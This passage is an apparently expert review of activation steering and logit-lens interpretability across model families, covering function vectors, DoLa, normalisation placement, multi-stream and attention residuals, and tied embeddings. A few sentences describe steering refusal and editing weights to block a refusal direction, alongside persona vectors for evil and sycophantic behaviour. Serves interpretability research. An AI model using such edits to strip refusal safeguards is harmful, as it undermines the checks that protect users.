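In a demonstration with full sentences, Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". Steering at layer 22 of Gemma made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13, the middle of the network and a common choice, changed nothing. The results were similar in OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI.

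### Which concepts can be steered?

It is harder to predict which concepts will respond to steering at all, and the lens could not do so on the original types of prompt. The correlation across concepts was 0.18, which was not significant. Billa attributes this to differences in prompt format and in the number of possible answers, and therefore wrote 25 new sets of prompts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "hot" and "cold". One set could not be used for steering, which left 24.

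On these sets, the correlation between peak lens accuracy and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens could hardly read and steering could hardly change. The table shows the correlation without those concepts.

| Model | All controlled concepts | Concepts with peak accuracy above 10 per cent | Number of these concepts |
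|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 14 |

With so few concepts, the values for Pythia and Gemma could be due to chance. In Gemma, for example, the lens was right for at best 41 per cent of the Europe and Asia prompts, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.20. For "plant" and "animal", the lens was right more often, at 49 per cent, but steering added only 0.04. Billa describes the relationship as weaker in smaller models, but the smallest of the five, Qwen2.5 1.5B, has the highest value, so the difference may be between families.

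Lens accuracy in Gemma also predicted steering effects in other models, with correlations of 0.85 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each model used its own vectors, so this is not evidence that directions transfer between models. It may only mean that the same prompts are easy for all of them. At its best layer, the lens was right 47 to 95 per cent of the time on prompts that Gemma answered correctly, and at most 17 per cent on those it got wrong. If no model gives the expected word for a prompt, the lens will score badly in all of them, and vectors computed from such prompts will probably be poor too.

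### A strange drop at the last layer

Lens accuracy in Qwen, Pythia and Gemma fell at the last layer, sometimes to almost zero. The tuned lens removed the drop in Qwen, raising last-layer accuracy on geography from 0.2 to 57.6 per cent, but not in Gemma. For Pythia, Billa reports in the main text that the drop disappeared, but in the appendix calls the tuned lens's effect neutral. Billa concludes that the drop in Qwen comes from a mismatch between the final normalisation and the states, and that Gemma's last layer represents information differently.

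Neither explanation fits the arithmetic of the lens, which must reproduce the model's own output after the last block. Gemma answered 60 per cent of the geography prompts correctly, so the lens should have scored 60 per cent there, but it scored 28. (Gemma has extra normalisation layers inside its blocks, but they can't cause a discrepancy after the last one.)

The code may have normalised the last state twice. Some libraries return that state with the final normalisation already applied, and a second pass would multiply each coordinate by its gain again. A tuned lens could learn to undo this. Double normalisation might also explain why steering at Gemma's last layer had almost no effect on geography, since a vector computed from normalised states could be much too short to shift unnormalised ones. This is a guess, but repeating the measurement on the state just before the final normalisation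 would show whether it is right. Until then, these last-layer results are weak evidence about steering at the output head.

### Steering where the lens finds no answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected steering to fail wherever the lens failed, but steering sometimes worked there. The study used *function vectors*, which represent a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, rather than a particular answer. Nadaf computed each vector by taking the average state at the last token of prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average for prompts without any. Adding the vector to a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task.

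Nadaf tested twelve tasks on six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. For each of the 72 combinations, Nadaf tried steering at many layers and strengths and kept the best result. Nadaf applied the lens to the last token's state in a prompt without examples, *before any steering*. The lens succeeded if the first token of the correct answer was among its top ten at some layer in more than 10 per cent of cases. Steering succeeded if its accuracy was above 10 per cent.

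| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

The lens and steering agreed in most combinations, but the gap was very large in some of the ten exceptions. When Llama's base model had to name capital cities, steering with a vector at layer 4 brought accuracy to 88 per cent, while the lens found the right token in at most 5.6 per cent of cases. Nadaf also states that steering matched or beat the lens for every task in every model, but the lens did better in three cases, all from Mistral.

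The gaps are less surprising given that the 5.6 per cent figure comes from the end of the network, where the lens shows the model's own output. The unsteered model was therefore rarely about to start with the expected token, and there may have been no answer to decode. A model can have learned a capital and still begin its reply differently. In Billa's experiment, for instance, Gemma continued "The capital of England is" with "a city of".

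The scoring also favoured steering. Steering usually counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the model's next five tokens, whereas the lens had to find the answer's first token immediately. One task, which accounts for three of the ten exceptions, was to give a word's first letter. The letter could appear anywhere in three tokens, so repeating the word would count as correct. Another exception was the task of naming a thing's category with Llama's base model, where steering accuracy averaged 8.5 per cent, below Nadaf's threshold.

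Two further checks tested whether the logit lens might have missed some answers. The first applied a simplified tuned lens to 14 exceptions, although the main results count only ten, and 13 remained exceptions. But this lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so it could not correct a rotation. The second trained a small neural network to recover the answer from the state, and succeeded in five of the ten cases. A control network trained on shuffled answers showed that the remaining cases needed careful interpretation. Objects have few possible colours, so a network could get the right colour into its top ten more than 80 per cent of the time by always listing the common ones.

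Nadaf also applied the lens after adding the vector. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the share of object colours readable through the lens rose from 1.2 to 91.8 per cent. In Llama's base model, the share of readable capitals never exceeded 7.8 per cent, even though steering worked. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral write the answer into the state, while those in Llama and Gemma change how later layers process that state. However, any token a model is about to produce must be readable through the lens at the last layer. A low share at every layer therefore suggests that the answer came a few tokens later, or began with a different token from the one Nadaf looked for. The apparent difference between families could partly reflect how each model starts its answers.

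### Direct and indirect effects

A vector added at an earlier layer can change the output in two ways. If $F_k$ is what block *k* adds normally and $F_k'$ is what it adds after steering, the new final state is

$$h_L' = h_L + v + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\big(F_k' - F_k\big)$$

The *direct effect* comes from *v* itself, and the *indirect effect* comes from the changes *v* causes in later blocks' outputs, which are included in the sum. Steering at the output head has only a direct effect.

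A vector can act purely indirectly if the two-token model has a third coordinate that the unembedding matrix ignores, and a later block that swaps the first two coordinates whenever the third is positive. Adding (0, 0, 1) to the state (3, 4, 0) has almost no direct effect. The lens's probability for B falls from 0.59 to 0.58, only because the state is slightly longer. The later block then swaps the coordinates, and B's final probability falls to 0.42. For the state (4, 3, 0), the same vector raises B's probability from 0.41 to 0.58, so it reverses the model's answer rather than consistently favoring one token.

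Function vectors probably work in a similar way. A vector for opposites must produce "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big", but a fixed vector acting only through the output head would favour roughly the same tokens each time. When Nadaf passed the vectors themselves through the output head, on average no more than 3.5 per cent of the top 50 tokens were correct answers for the task, even for tasks with over 90 per cent accuracy. The vectors also tended to work best in early layers, which leaves many later blocks to process them.

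Each of Billa's vectors favours one answer, so it can act directly. Passing a vector through the output head gave a score for its target token, and in three models this score correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84. In Gemma, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the target ranked third for the Europe and Asia vector but 15,198th for the "even" and "odd" vector. Steering with the second vector barely worked, although the lens had been right for up to 27 per cent of those prompts.

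Both studies can therefore be right, but this is an interpretation, because neither separated direct from indirect effects for the same vector. A researcher could separate them by adding the vector while holding the output of every later block at its unsteered value, so that any remaining effect would be direct. Sinii and colleagues came close to this when they made a vector skip Qwen's last block.

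Bhalla and colleagues also found that edits made with sparse autoencoders were nearly perpendicular to those made with the lens, even when both got the model to mention the same topic. The autoencoder edits probably did little to raise the topic word's score directly, so their effect may have been indirect.

Steering strength may explain some of the disagreement too. Nadaf tried at least eight strengths and reported the best, whereas Billa generally added the vector once at its natural length. A stronger vector might have worked at some of the middle layers where Billa saw no effect. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 1B, Billa steered refusal, which, like a task, doesn't depend on one particular token, and found that steering worked from the middle of the network onwards.

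### DoLa

Researchers can also use lens readings to change a model's output without editing any state. Chuang and colleagues proposed DoLa in 2024 to make models more factual. It compares the final output with the lens's reading at an earlier layer. Chuang and colleagues assume that later layers contribute factual knowledge, so a token that gains probability between the two is more likely to be true.

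For each new token, DoLa first finds the earlier layer whose reading differs most from the final distribution. If $q_L$ is the final distribution and $q_P$ is the reading at that layer, the new score of token *x* is

$$s(x) = \log\frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)}$$

DoLa excludes tokens that are too improbable and applies softmax to the rest. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. Its final output gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.3. The earlier reading gave "Sydney" 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.1. The ratios of final to earlier probability are 1 for "Sydney" and 3 for "Canberra", so if only these two tokens remain, DoLa gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.75.

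*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. It used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, and FACTOR, which checks whether a model prefers the true continuation of a news text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | TruthfulQA | With DoLa | FACTOR | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 25.7 | 31.8 | 58 | 63 |
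| Llama 2 7B | 28.5 | 28.9 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 2 70B | 35.0 | 34.0 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.0 | 31.7 | 76 | 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.8 | 35.4 | 85 | 86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 22.5 | 26.1 | 51 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6 | 31.6 | 76 | 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25.1 | 25.1 | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 35.5 | 37.3 | 69 | 68 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44.2 | 39.2 | 82 | 82 |

Only Llama 1, the family in the original study, improved clearly on both tests. Qwen 2 72B lost five points on TruthfulQA. The result for Qwen 2 7B is uncertain because the study's main results show a drop from 39 to 37 per cent, while its detailed results, used here, show a gain. For each model, Da Silva and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on the test itself, so even these modest figures overstate DoLa's benefit.

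Da Silva and colleagues also found a flaw in how the original study measured some of its gains. The study added up DoLa's scores over each answer's tokens without first applying softmax. The scores were all positive, so longer answers got higher totals, and in several TruthfulQA questions the longest answer is the right one. Da Silva and colleagues produced similar gains without contrasting layers. They shifted an ordinary model's logits to make them positive, added 20 to each and skipped the softmax. This raised Llama 2 7B from 28.5 to 33.5 per cent.

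DoLa's assumption seems to be wrong for most of these models. Under the logit lens, the token probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low through the early layers and began to rise at the same layer. Subtracting an early layer's predictions therefore does little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In OLMo's published intermediate checkpoints, this pattern was already present after 100 billion tokens of training.

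### Function vectors and task vectors in 36 models

Da Silva and colleagues also tested function vectors in their original form, which Todd and colleagues built from attention heads. Todd's method averages each head's output over prompts with ten worked examples, then inserts that average into prompts with scrambled examples to measure how far it restores the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the heads that best restore the answer.

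A *task vector*, from Hendel and colleagues, is simpler. It is the whole state at one layer of a prompt with worked examples, and it replaces the state in a prompt without them. One formula covers both methods:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + \lambda v$$

For a function vector, α is 1, so the vector is added to the state. For a task vector, α is 0 and λ is 1, so the vector replaces the state at that position.

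Da Silva and colleagues tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on eleven tasks such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. They compared each steered model's accuracy with its accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table shows the percentage of model and task combinations in which steering recovered at least a given share of the model's five-example accuracy.

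| Method | Half | Three-quarters | 90 per cent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Even with the best layer, strength and number of heads found by search, function vectors failed to recover half of the accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations of model and task. Some models did not respond at any layer, and the best layer in the others varied widely between models and tasks. On the capitals task in Mistral 7B, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 attention heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. Post-training tended to make function vectors work better and task vectors work worse. Task vectors were more dependable in large models, and worked reasonably well in all seven models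 with at least 13 billion parameters.

Nadaf's simpler vectors passed the 10 per cent threshold in 68 of 72 combinations, but results differed greatly between families. Accuracy at naming a thing's category was 8.5 per cent in Llama's base model and 90.2 per cent in Gemma's. Writing a word in capital letters worked in 41 to 87 per cent of cases in Llama and Gemma, but in only 3 to 9 per cent in Mistral.

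Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layer and attention head counts, state sizes, vocabularies, activation functions, types of attention and context lengths, but found no architectural pattern that explained the failures. Gemma 2 9B was the one clear outlier under the logit lens, which gave its top token a probability of nearly 1 even in early layers. Da Silva and colleagues suspect that training matters more than architecture, either through the data or through a second stage of pretraining on higher-quality text. In OLMo, they found no significant difference before and after the second stage, but they lacked the resources to train otherwise identical models on different data.

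## Does the placement of normalisation layers matter?

GPT-2, Llama and Qwen3 are pre-norm models, and most of the evidence so far comes from models like them. Google's Gemma 2 and 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and 3 place their normalisation differently, and some models from 2026 replace the single residual stream. Nearly all of these models end in an output head, but an edit made several layers earlier can reach the head in a very different form.

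### Four kinds of block

Let *S* be a sublayer (attention or feed-forward) and *N* a normalisation. A block applies one of these updates twice, once for each sublayer:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Pre-norm:}\quad & h \leftarrow h + S(N(h)) \\
\text{Post-norm:}\quad & h \leftarrow N(h + S(h)) \\
\text{Before and after:}\quad & h \leftarrow h + N_2(S(N_1(h))) \\
\text{Outputs only:}\quad & h \leftarrow h + N(S(h))
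\end{aligned}$$

| Design | Examples | Separate final normalisation | Do sublayer outputs add up to the final state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | GPT-2, Llama, Qwen3 | yes | yes |
| Post-norm | the original Transformer, OPT-350M | no | no |
| Before and after | Gemma 2 and 3 | yes | yes, once normalised |
| Outputs only | OLMo 2 and 3 | yes | yes, once normalised |

*Peri-LN* (2025) treats Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 as one design because both normalise sublayer outputs. However, Gemma 2 also normalises the input each sublayer takes from the residual stream, and OLMo 2 does not.

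Post-norm models need no separate final normalisation because the last block already returns a normalised state (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs*). The model still normalises a vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, so the architectures still share this structure at the end of the network.

In a post-norm model, each normalisation rescales everything written before it, so a steering vector added at the start can shrink as it passes through later sublayers. Suppose each sublayer writes a vector that is perpendicular to the state and equally long. The sum is √2 times longer than the state, so the normalisation divides it by √2. After ten sublayers, the steering vector has shrunk to 1/32 of its original size, unless later blocks reinforce it. In a pre-norm model, ten perpendicular writes of the state's original length would make the state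 about 3.3 times longer, and the final normalisation would shrink the steering vector only by that factor.

The logit lens still produces scores at every layer of a post-norm model, but the usual justification for it fails because the final state is not the earlier state plus what later layers add. Functional sharing is therefore doubtful for edits at middle layers. Few current models use post-norm, so there is little evidence either way.

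Unlike the other OPT models, which are pre-norm, OPT-350M is post-norm and has no separate final normalisation. Its states have 1,024 coordinates and its token vectors have 512, so an extra matrix reduces the final state to 512 coordinates before the unembedding. A tool that multiplies the state directly by the unembedding matrix will fail because the sizes don't match. A fixed vector added after the last normalisation still acts as a logit bias, because the extra matrix and the unembedding are both linear.

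Placement can make little difference to how well a model predicts text. Ren and colleagues trained nine-layer models to imitate Qwen3 8B. When they trained all the layers together, the prediction error was 2.7603 with pre-norm and 2.7607 with post-norm. When they added the layers in three stages, the error was lower with post-norm (2.7330) than with pre-norm (2.7658). Steering both the pre-norm and post-norm models from such a comparison would help separate the effect of placement from other differences between families.

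### Editing a sublayer whose output is normalised

In Gemma and OLMo, a sublayer with output *a* writes the following to the residual stream, where $r_a$ is the root mean square of *a*:

$$g \odot \frac{a}{r_a}$$

Doubling the weights of the sublayer's last matrix doubles both *a* and $r_a$, so the model behaves as before. In Llama, the same edit would double the sublayer's contribution.

Suppose a sublayer in the two-token model returns (0.3, 0.4). In a pre-norm model, it writes this vector to the residual stream unchanged, while with output normalisation and a gain of 1 it writes (0.85, 1.13). If a researcher changes the sublayer's bias so that it returns (3.3, 0.4), the pre-norm model writes exactly (3, 0) more than before. The model with output normalisation now writes (1.40, 0.17), a change of (0.55, −0.96). Most of this change is a decrease in B's coordinate, although the edit added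 nothing to that coordinate. Adding (3, 0) directly to the residual stream, after the sublayer has written to it, has the intended effect on the stream in both models.

Normalisation placement affects weight edits that block a direction. In a pre-norm model, a researcher can stop sublayers from writing along a refusal direction by removing that direction from each sublayer's output matrix. With output normalisation, the gain is applied after this matrix and can bring the direction back. If the blocked direction is (1, −1), an edited sublayer might return (2, 2), which has no component along it. Normalisation rescales this to (1, 1), and gains of 1 and 2 then turn it into (1, 2), which has a component along the blocked direction. The researcher should instead remove (1, −2), the blocked direction multiplied elementwise by the gains.

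Output normalisation also complicates attribution to attention heads. The model sums the heads' outputs and normalises the total, so removing one head rescales all the others. Rushing and Nanda found this kind of self-repair at the final normalisation, and in Gemma and OLMo it can occur in every sublayer. Direct logit attribution therefore has to freeze two scales for each head, one from the output normalisation and one from the final normalisation.

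In models with output normalisation, the effect of strong pushes to the residual stream should still saturate, as it does in pre-norm models. The proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues relies on later blocks adding only a bounded amount to the stream, which output normalisation guarantees.

### State lengths in seven models

Output normalisation limits how fast the residual stream can grow. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that, with normalisation before and after each sublayer, the average size of a state's coordinates grows at most linearly with depth. Pre-norm has no such limit.

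Gemma's states vary more in length than those of other models. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured state lengths three-quarters of the way through seven models, on ten collections of text. The table gives the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, averaged over the collections.

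| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6.0 | 365.3 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 8.8 | 126.1 | 89.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0 | 140.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8 | 149.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 7.7 | 220.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2 | 478.8 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 52.7 | 99.6 | 21.1 |

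At the last prompt token, Gemma's variation ranged from 17 per cent on biomedical questions to 88 per cent on scientific papers. No Llama or Qwen model exceeded 15 per cent on any collection. These results are consistent with the growth limit, which sets only a maximum and does not determine how much states vary below it.

The contrast depends on which tokens are measured. Over all prompt tokens, Gemma varies the least, because the first token in Llama and Qwen models often has a very long state. Over generated tokens, Gemma is much closer to the other instruction-tuned models, and the Llama base model varies the most. That model has the same architecture as its instruction-tuned version, so training must also matter.

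Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's output normalisation causes the variation, but they did not test this. They measured only one Gemma model and no OLMo model, so the cause could be something else about Gemma.

### What varying lengths do to a fixed dose

A fixed steering vector turns a short state further than a long one. Suppose the average state has a length of 100 and a researcher adds a perpendicular vector of length 50. If lengths vary by 8 per cent, states one standard deviation below and above the average have lengths of 92 and 108, and the vector turns them by 29 and 25 degrees. With Gemma's 52.7 per cent, the lengths are 47 and 153, and the vector turns them by 47 and 18 degrees, so a strength that suits one prompt may be far too high for another.

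The remedy is to set the strength separately for each token. Let *c* be the cosine similarity between a state of length $\|h\|$ and a steering direction of length 1. To raise it to a target γ, Aparin and Gaintseva derive the strength

$$\alpha = \|h\|\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right)$$

For a state perpendicular to the steering direction and a target of 0.5, α is 0.58 times the state's length. Finding a single strength that would instead reach the target on average required searching a much wider range for Gemma than for the other models.

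A state's length affects how strong an intervention needs to be, but carries little information about the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The classifiers performed almost as well on states rescaled to the same length as on the original states, but those given only the length performed close to chance. This held for Gemma too, so its varying lengths do not mean that it represents these concepts differently.

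However, changing the length of a steered state affects the quality of the text. With a target cosine of 0.7, making the steered states 20 per cent longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. The measures of truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity moved by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state has more room for other information.

Another possible explanation lies in the arithmetic of the blocks. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, each sublayer normalises its input, so making the state 20 per cent longer doesn't change what the next sublayer receives. But that sublayer then adds its output to a longer state, which changes the state's direction less. Lengthening the state therefore affects the final direction in the same way as shrinking everything later sublayers write. This would limit the damage if those sublayers react badly to an unusual state.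 In OLMo, sublayers read the unnormalised state, so a change in length could also alter what they compute.

The problem should be smaller at the output head, because lengths varied least after the last block in all seven models. Functional sharing between Gemma and the pre-norm families is therefore plausible, as long as the dose depends on the state's length. Some direct evidence exists for both designs with output normalisation. Nadaf steered Gemma 2 9B with function vectors, and Billa steered Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 1B at layers that were readable with the logit lens. These results don't show that a direction from Llama would work in Gemma, because each vector came from the model it steered.

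### Persona steering in Gemma 3

A method for choosing where to steer worked less neatly in Gemma 3 than in Llama and Qwen. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for six personas, including evil, humorous and sycophantic ones, at every layer of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each model, the vector's direction changed sharply at one attention layer, usually layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and then stayed nearly constant.

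Three attention heads in that layer contributed most to the persona. Izawa and colleagues compared steering only those heads with steering the residual stream, the whole attention output, or a larger set of heads. They scored each method by how far it could change the persona while keeping the text coherent. Steering the three heads scored highest in 11 of 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

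In Gemma 3 12B, the persona vectors changed direction sharply at several layers. Steering the attention output was effective at six or more layers between 18 and 28, so the geometry did not identify a single place to intervene. The output stayed coherent even when the persona was strongest. If the vector was added before Gemma's output normalisation, the normalisation would have capped its effect, which might explain the coherence.

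Normalisation alone does not explain the difference, because Qwen3-30B-A3B is a pre-norm model and it also had no clear transition and responded at several layers. It is larger than the two main models, and it is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only some of its feed-forward networks. Gemma 3 is also larger and mixes two kinds of attention. Steering a few attention heads could produce a persona in all four models, though the location of the effect differed.

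### Several residual streams

Some models now keep several residual streams side by side. The four-branch Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is one, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash are others. The DeepSeek models use *manifold-constrained hyper-connections*, from *mHC* (2025). If *X* is a matrix with one stream in each row, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) gives the update as

$$X \leftarrow BX + C\,F(AX)$$

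*A* combines the streams into one input for the layer *F*, *B* mixes the streams with one another, and *C* scales the layer's output for each stream. The model computes all three partly from the current state. Earlier versions of the design often became unstable in training, so *B* must have no negative entries and its rows and columns must each sum to 1.

These constraints help anyone who wants to steer the model. Because the columns of *B* add up to 1, mixing leaves the sum of the streams unchanged. That sum behaves like an ordinary residual stream, except that the strength of each write varies with the input. Because the rows add up to 1, a vector added to all four streams is still there in full, in all four, after the mixing. A vector added to just one stream can leak into the others. (DeepSeek approximates the constraints with 20 rounds of rescaling, so these results are very slightly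 inexact.)

At the end of the model, a separate component combines the four streams into one vector before the final RMSNorm, as Raschka's diagram of V4-Pro and NVIDIA's code documentation show. The output head therefore receives a single vector, so V4-Pro still shares this part of its structure with other model families. At earlier layers, a researcher using the logit lens must choose whether to apply the final combining step early, average the streams, or read each one separately, and the results may differ.

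The streams are not interchangeable. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained and released a four-stream model with 781 million parameters. They set two streams to zero at a layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the change in the output this undid. With streams 1 and 3 disabled, restoring stream 3 undid 82 per cent of the change on average, and restoring stream 1 undid 67 per cent. Streams 0 and 2 were more evenly matched, at 81 and 75 per cent. They note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to multi-stream models.

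In their model, the streams became more alike towards the last layer, but DeepSeek's may not. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* that the streams in V4-Flash keep distinct directions. A typical sublayer effectively uses about two of the four streams, and the dominant stream changes with depth. A vector added to one stream could therefore have a strong effect at one layer and a weak one at another, so adding it to all four seems safer.

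The page *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* provides Jacobian lenses for V4-Flash fitted on only 25 short texts, compared with a thousand in the original method. One version treats the mixing weights as constants, much as direct logit attribution freezes the normalisation scale. Reading methods can therefore be adapted to several streams, but neither these lenses nor the experiments by Peng and colleagues show that steering towards a behaviour works as it does in Llama. Transferring a vector from Llama would require a rule for dividing it among the streams, in addition to any fitted map.

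### Attention over earlier layers

*Attention Residuals*, a design from the team behind the Kimi models, removes the running sum. In a pre-norm model, every earlier output has the same weight in the sum, so each one makes up a smaller share as the network gets deeper. The Kimi team call this dilution, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts. Their design lets each layer choose how much of each earlier output to read. If $v_0$ is the token embedding and $v_i$ is the output of layer *i*, *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer *l* as

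$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_l\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(q_l\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}$$

where $q_l$ is a learned vector for that layer (with the index simplified here). The weights add up to 1, so the input is a weighted average.

The full version has to keep every earlier output in memory. A version that needs less memory adds up the outputs within each group of layers and attends over the groups. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large model that uses this second version, with four Transformer blocks in each group.

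In the full version, the usual steering method doesn't work as intended, because only layer *l* receives a vector added to $a_l$. The next layer builds its input from the stored outputs, which do not include the vector, so the vector has no direct path to the output head. To make it persist, a researcher has to add it to a stored output $v_i$. Each later layer then weights it differently, and the vector can change that weight because it also changes $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)$. In the grouped version, a vector added to a group's running sum stays in that group's total, but later layers still weight the total differently.

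The logit lens also becomes ambiguous, because the same stored outputs give different legitimate readings depending only on how they are weighted. Suppose the stored outputs in the two-token model are (4, 0) and (0, 4). A layer that weights them 0.9 and 0.1 receives (3.6, 0.4), from which the output head would give A a probability of 0.78. A layer that weights them 0.2 and 0.8 receives (0.8, 3.2), and the probability of A would be 0.26.

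The output head presumably receives one more weighted average, formed after the last layer. If so, structural sharing still holds at the head, and a fixed vector added there after the normalisation is still a logit bias. At earlier layers even structural sharing fails, because there is no running state to edit, so a direction found in Llama's residual stream would have no obvious counterpart.

### Models without normalisation

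Removing normalisation keeps the sum but changes how the output head processes it. In the GPT-2 models from which Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm, the sum is divided by a constant. A fixed vector added after the last block is therefore a logit bias, even if it is added before the step that used to be the final normalisation, and its effect does not saturate as the vector is scaled up. The logit lens works as before, and structural sharing holds except that the input-dependent division is missing. Functional sharing holds only for vectors small enough that they would hardly have changed the divisor in a model with normalisation.

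*Dynamic Tanh*, a replacement for normalisation that researchers proposed in 2025, squashes each coordinate separately:

$$x_i \mapsto g_i \tanh(\beta x_i) + b_i$$

where β is a learned number. With β set to 0.25, gains of 1 and no bias, the state (3, 4) in the two-token model gives B a probability of 0.53, and (30, 40) gives it 0.50. RMSNorm gives 0.57 for both. Adding (3, 0) to (3, 4) raises A's logit from 0.64 to 0.91 and leaves B's at 0.76, whereas RMSNorm would also lower B's. A strong push still saturates, but each coordinate has its own limit, so pushing one coordinate no longer weakens the others. The logit lens remains available. A steering strength expressed as a fraction of the state's length, however, no longer has a consistent meaning at the output head, since the same fraction can have a large effect on a short state and almost none on a long one.

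## Do tied embeddings and other changes to the unembedding matter?

Some models tie the unembedding matrix to the input embeddings, and some add a bias to the logits, multiply them by a constant or cap them. Tying doesn't interfere with adding a vector at the output head, but it does affect logit lens results in early layers. It also means that any edit to the unembedding matrix changes the input embeddings.

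### One vector for two jobs

In a tied model, the vector that represents a token as input is also the row that scores it as output. Before the first block, the state is just the input token's vector $w_x$ (plus a position vector in GPT-2). With a final RMSNorm and a gain of 1, the logit lens gives token *u* the score

$$y_u = \frac{w_u\cdot w_x}{r}$$

where *r* is the root mean square of $w_x$. If all rows have the same length, none has a larger dot product with $w_x$ than $w_x$ itself, so the lens returns the input token. In a tied version of the two-token model, A enters as (1, 0) and the lens gives A a probability of 0.80. An untied model could just as well embed A as (0, 1), and the lens would then give B 0.80.

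The rows of a real embedding matrix differ in length, but in an informal check on GPT-2, scoring each token's vector against the whole matrix nearly always ranked that token first. Untied models have no such built-in tendency. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared the two vectors that an untied version of OLMo-1B stores for each token. Their average cosine similarity was 0.012, which is almost perpendicular. In a tied model it is always 1, because both vectors are the same.

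Tying also makes the direct path from input to output symmetric. Apart from the division by *r*, "York" gets the same score after "New" as "New" gets after "York". The blocks have to make these scores differ. They also have to outweigh the high score that the direct path gives the input token itself, which is rarely the right next token. GPT-2 does this within a block or so, but Belrose and colleagues found that BLOOM and OPT-125M often need more than half their layers. Tying can explain why the input token scores high at first, but not why this lasts so much longer in some models.

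### How tying shapes the matrix

A tied matrix seems to end up mostly as an output matrix, even though the model also uses it for input. Lopardo and colleagues compared three tied models with similar untied ones. For each token, they found its ten nearest neighbours in the tied matrix and measured how many were also its neighbours in the untied model's output and input matrices. They also trained a tuned lens on each model. The last two columns show how far the lens's prediction at the input layer diverges from the model's output, in bits.

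| Tied and untied model | Other differences | Neighbours shared with output matrix | Neighbours shared with input matrix | Lens, tied | Lens, untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, two releases | training data | 73% | 50% | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B and 8B | size | 71% | 37% | 25 | 12 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B | vocabulary, design | 41% | 37% | 17 | 7 |

The likely cause is an imbalance in training. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that every row of the output matrix affects the prediction at every training step, whereas a token's input vector matters only when the token appears in the text. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch, about 70 per cent of the shared matrix's gradient (the signal that adjusts its weights) during the first 1,000 steps came from its use as the output matrix.

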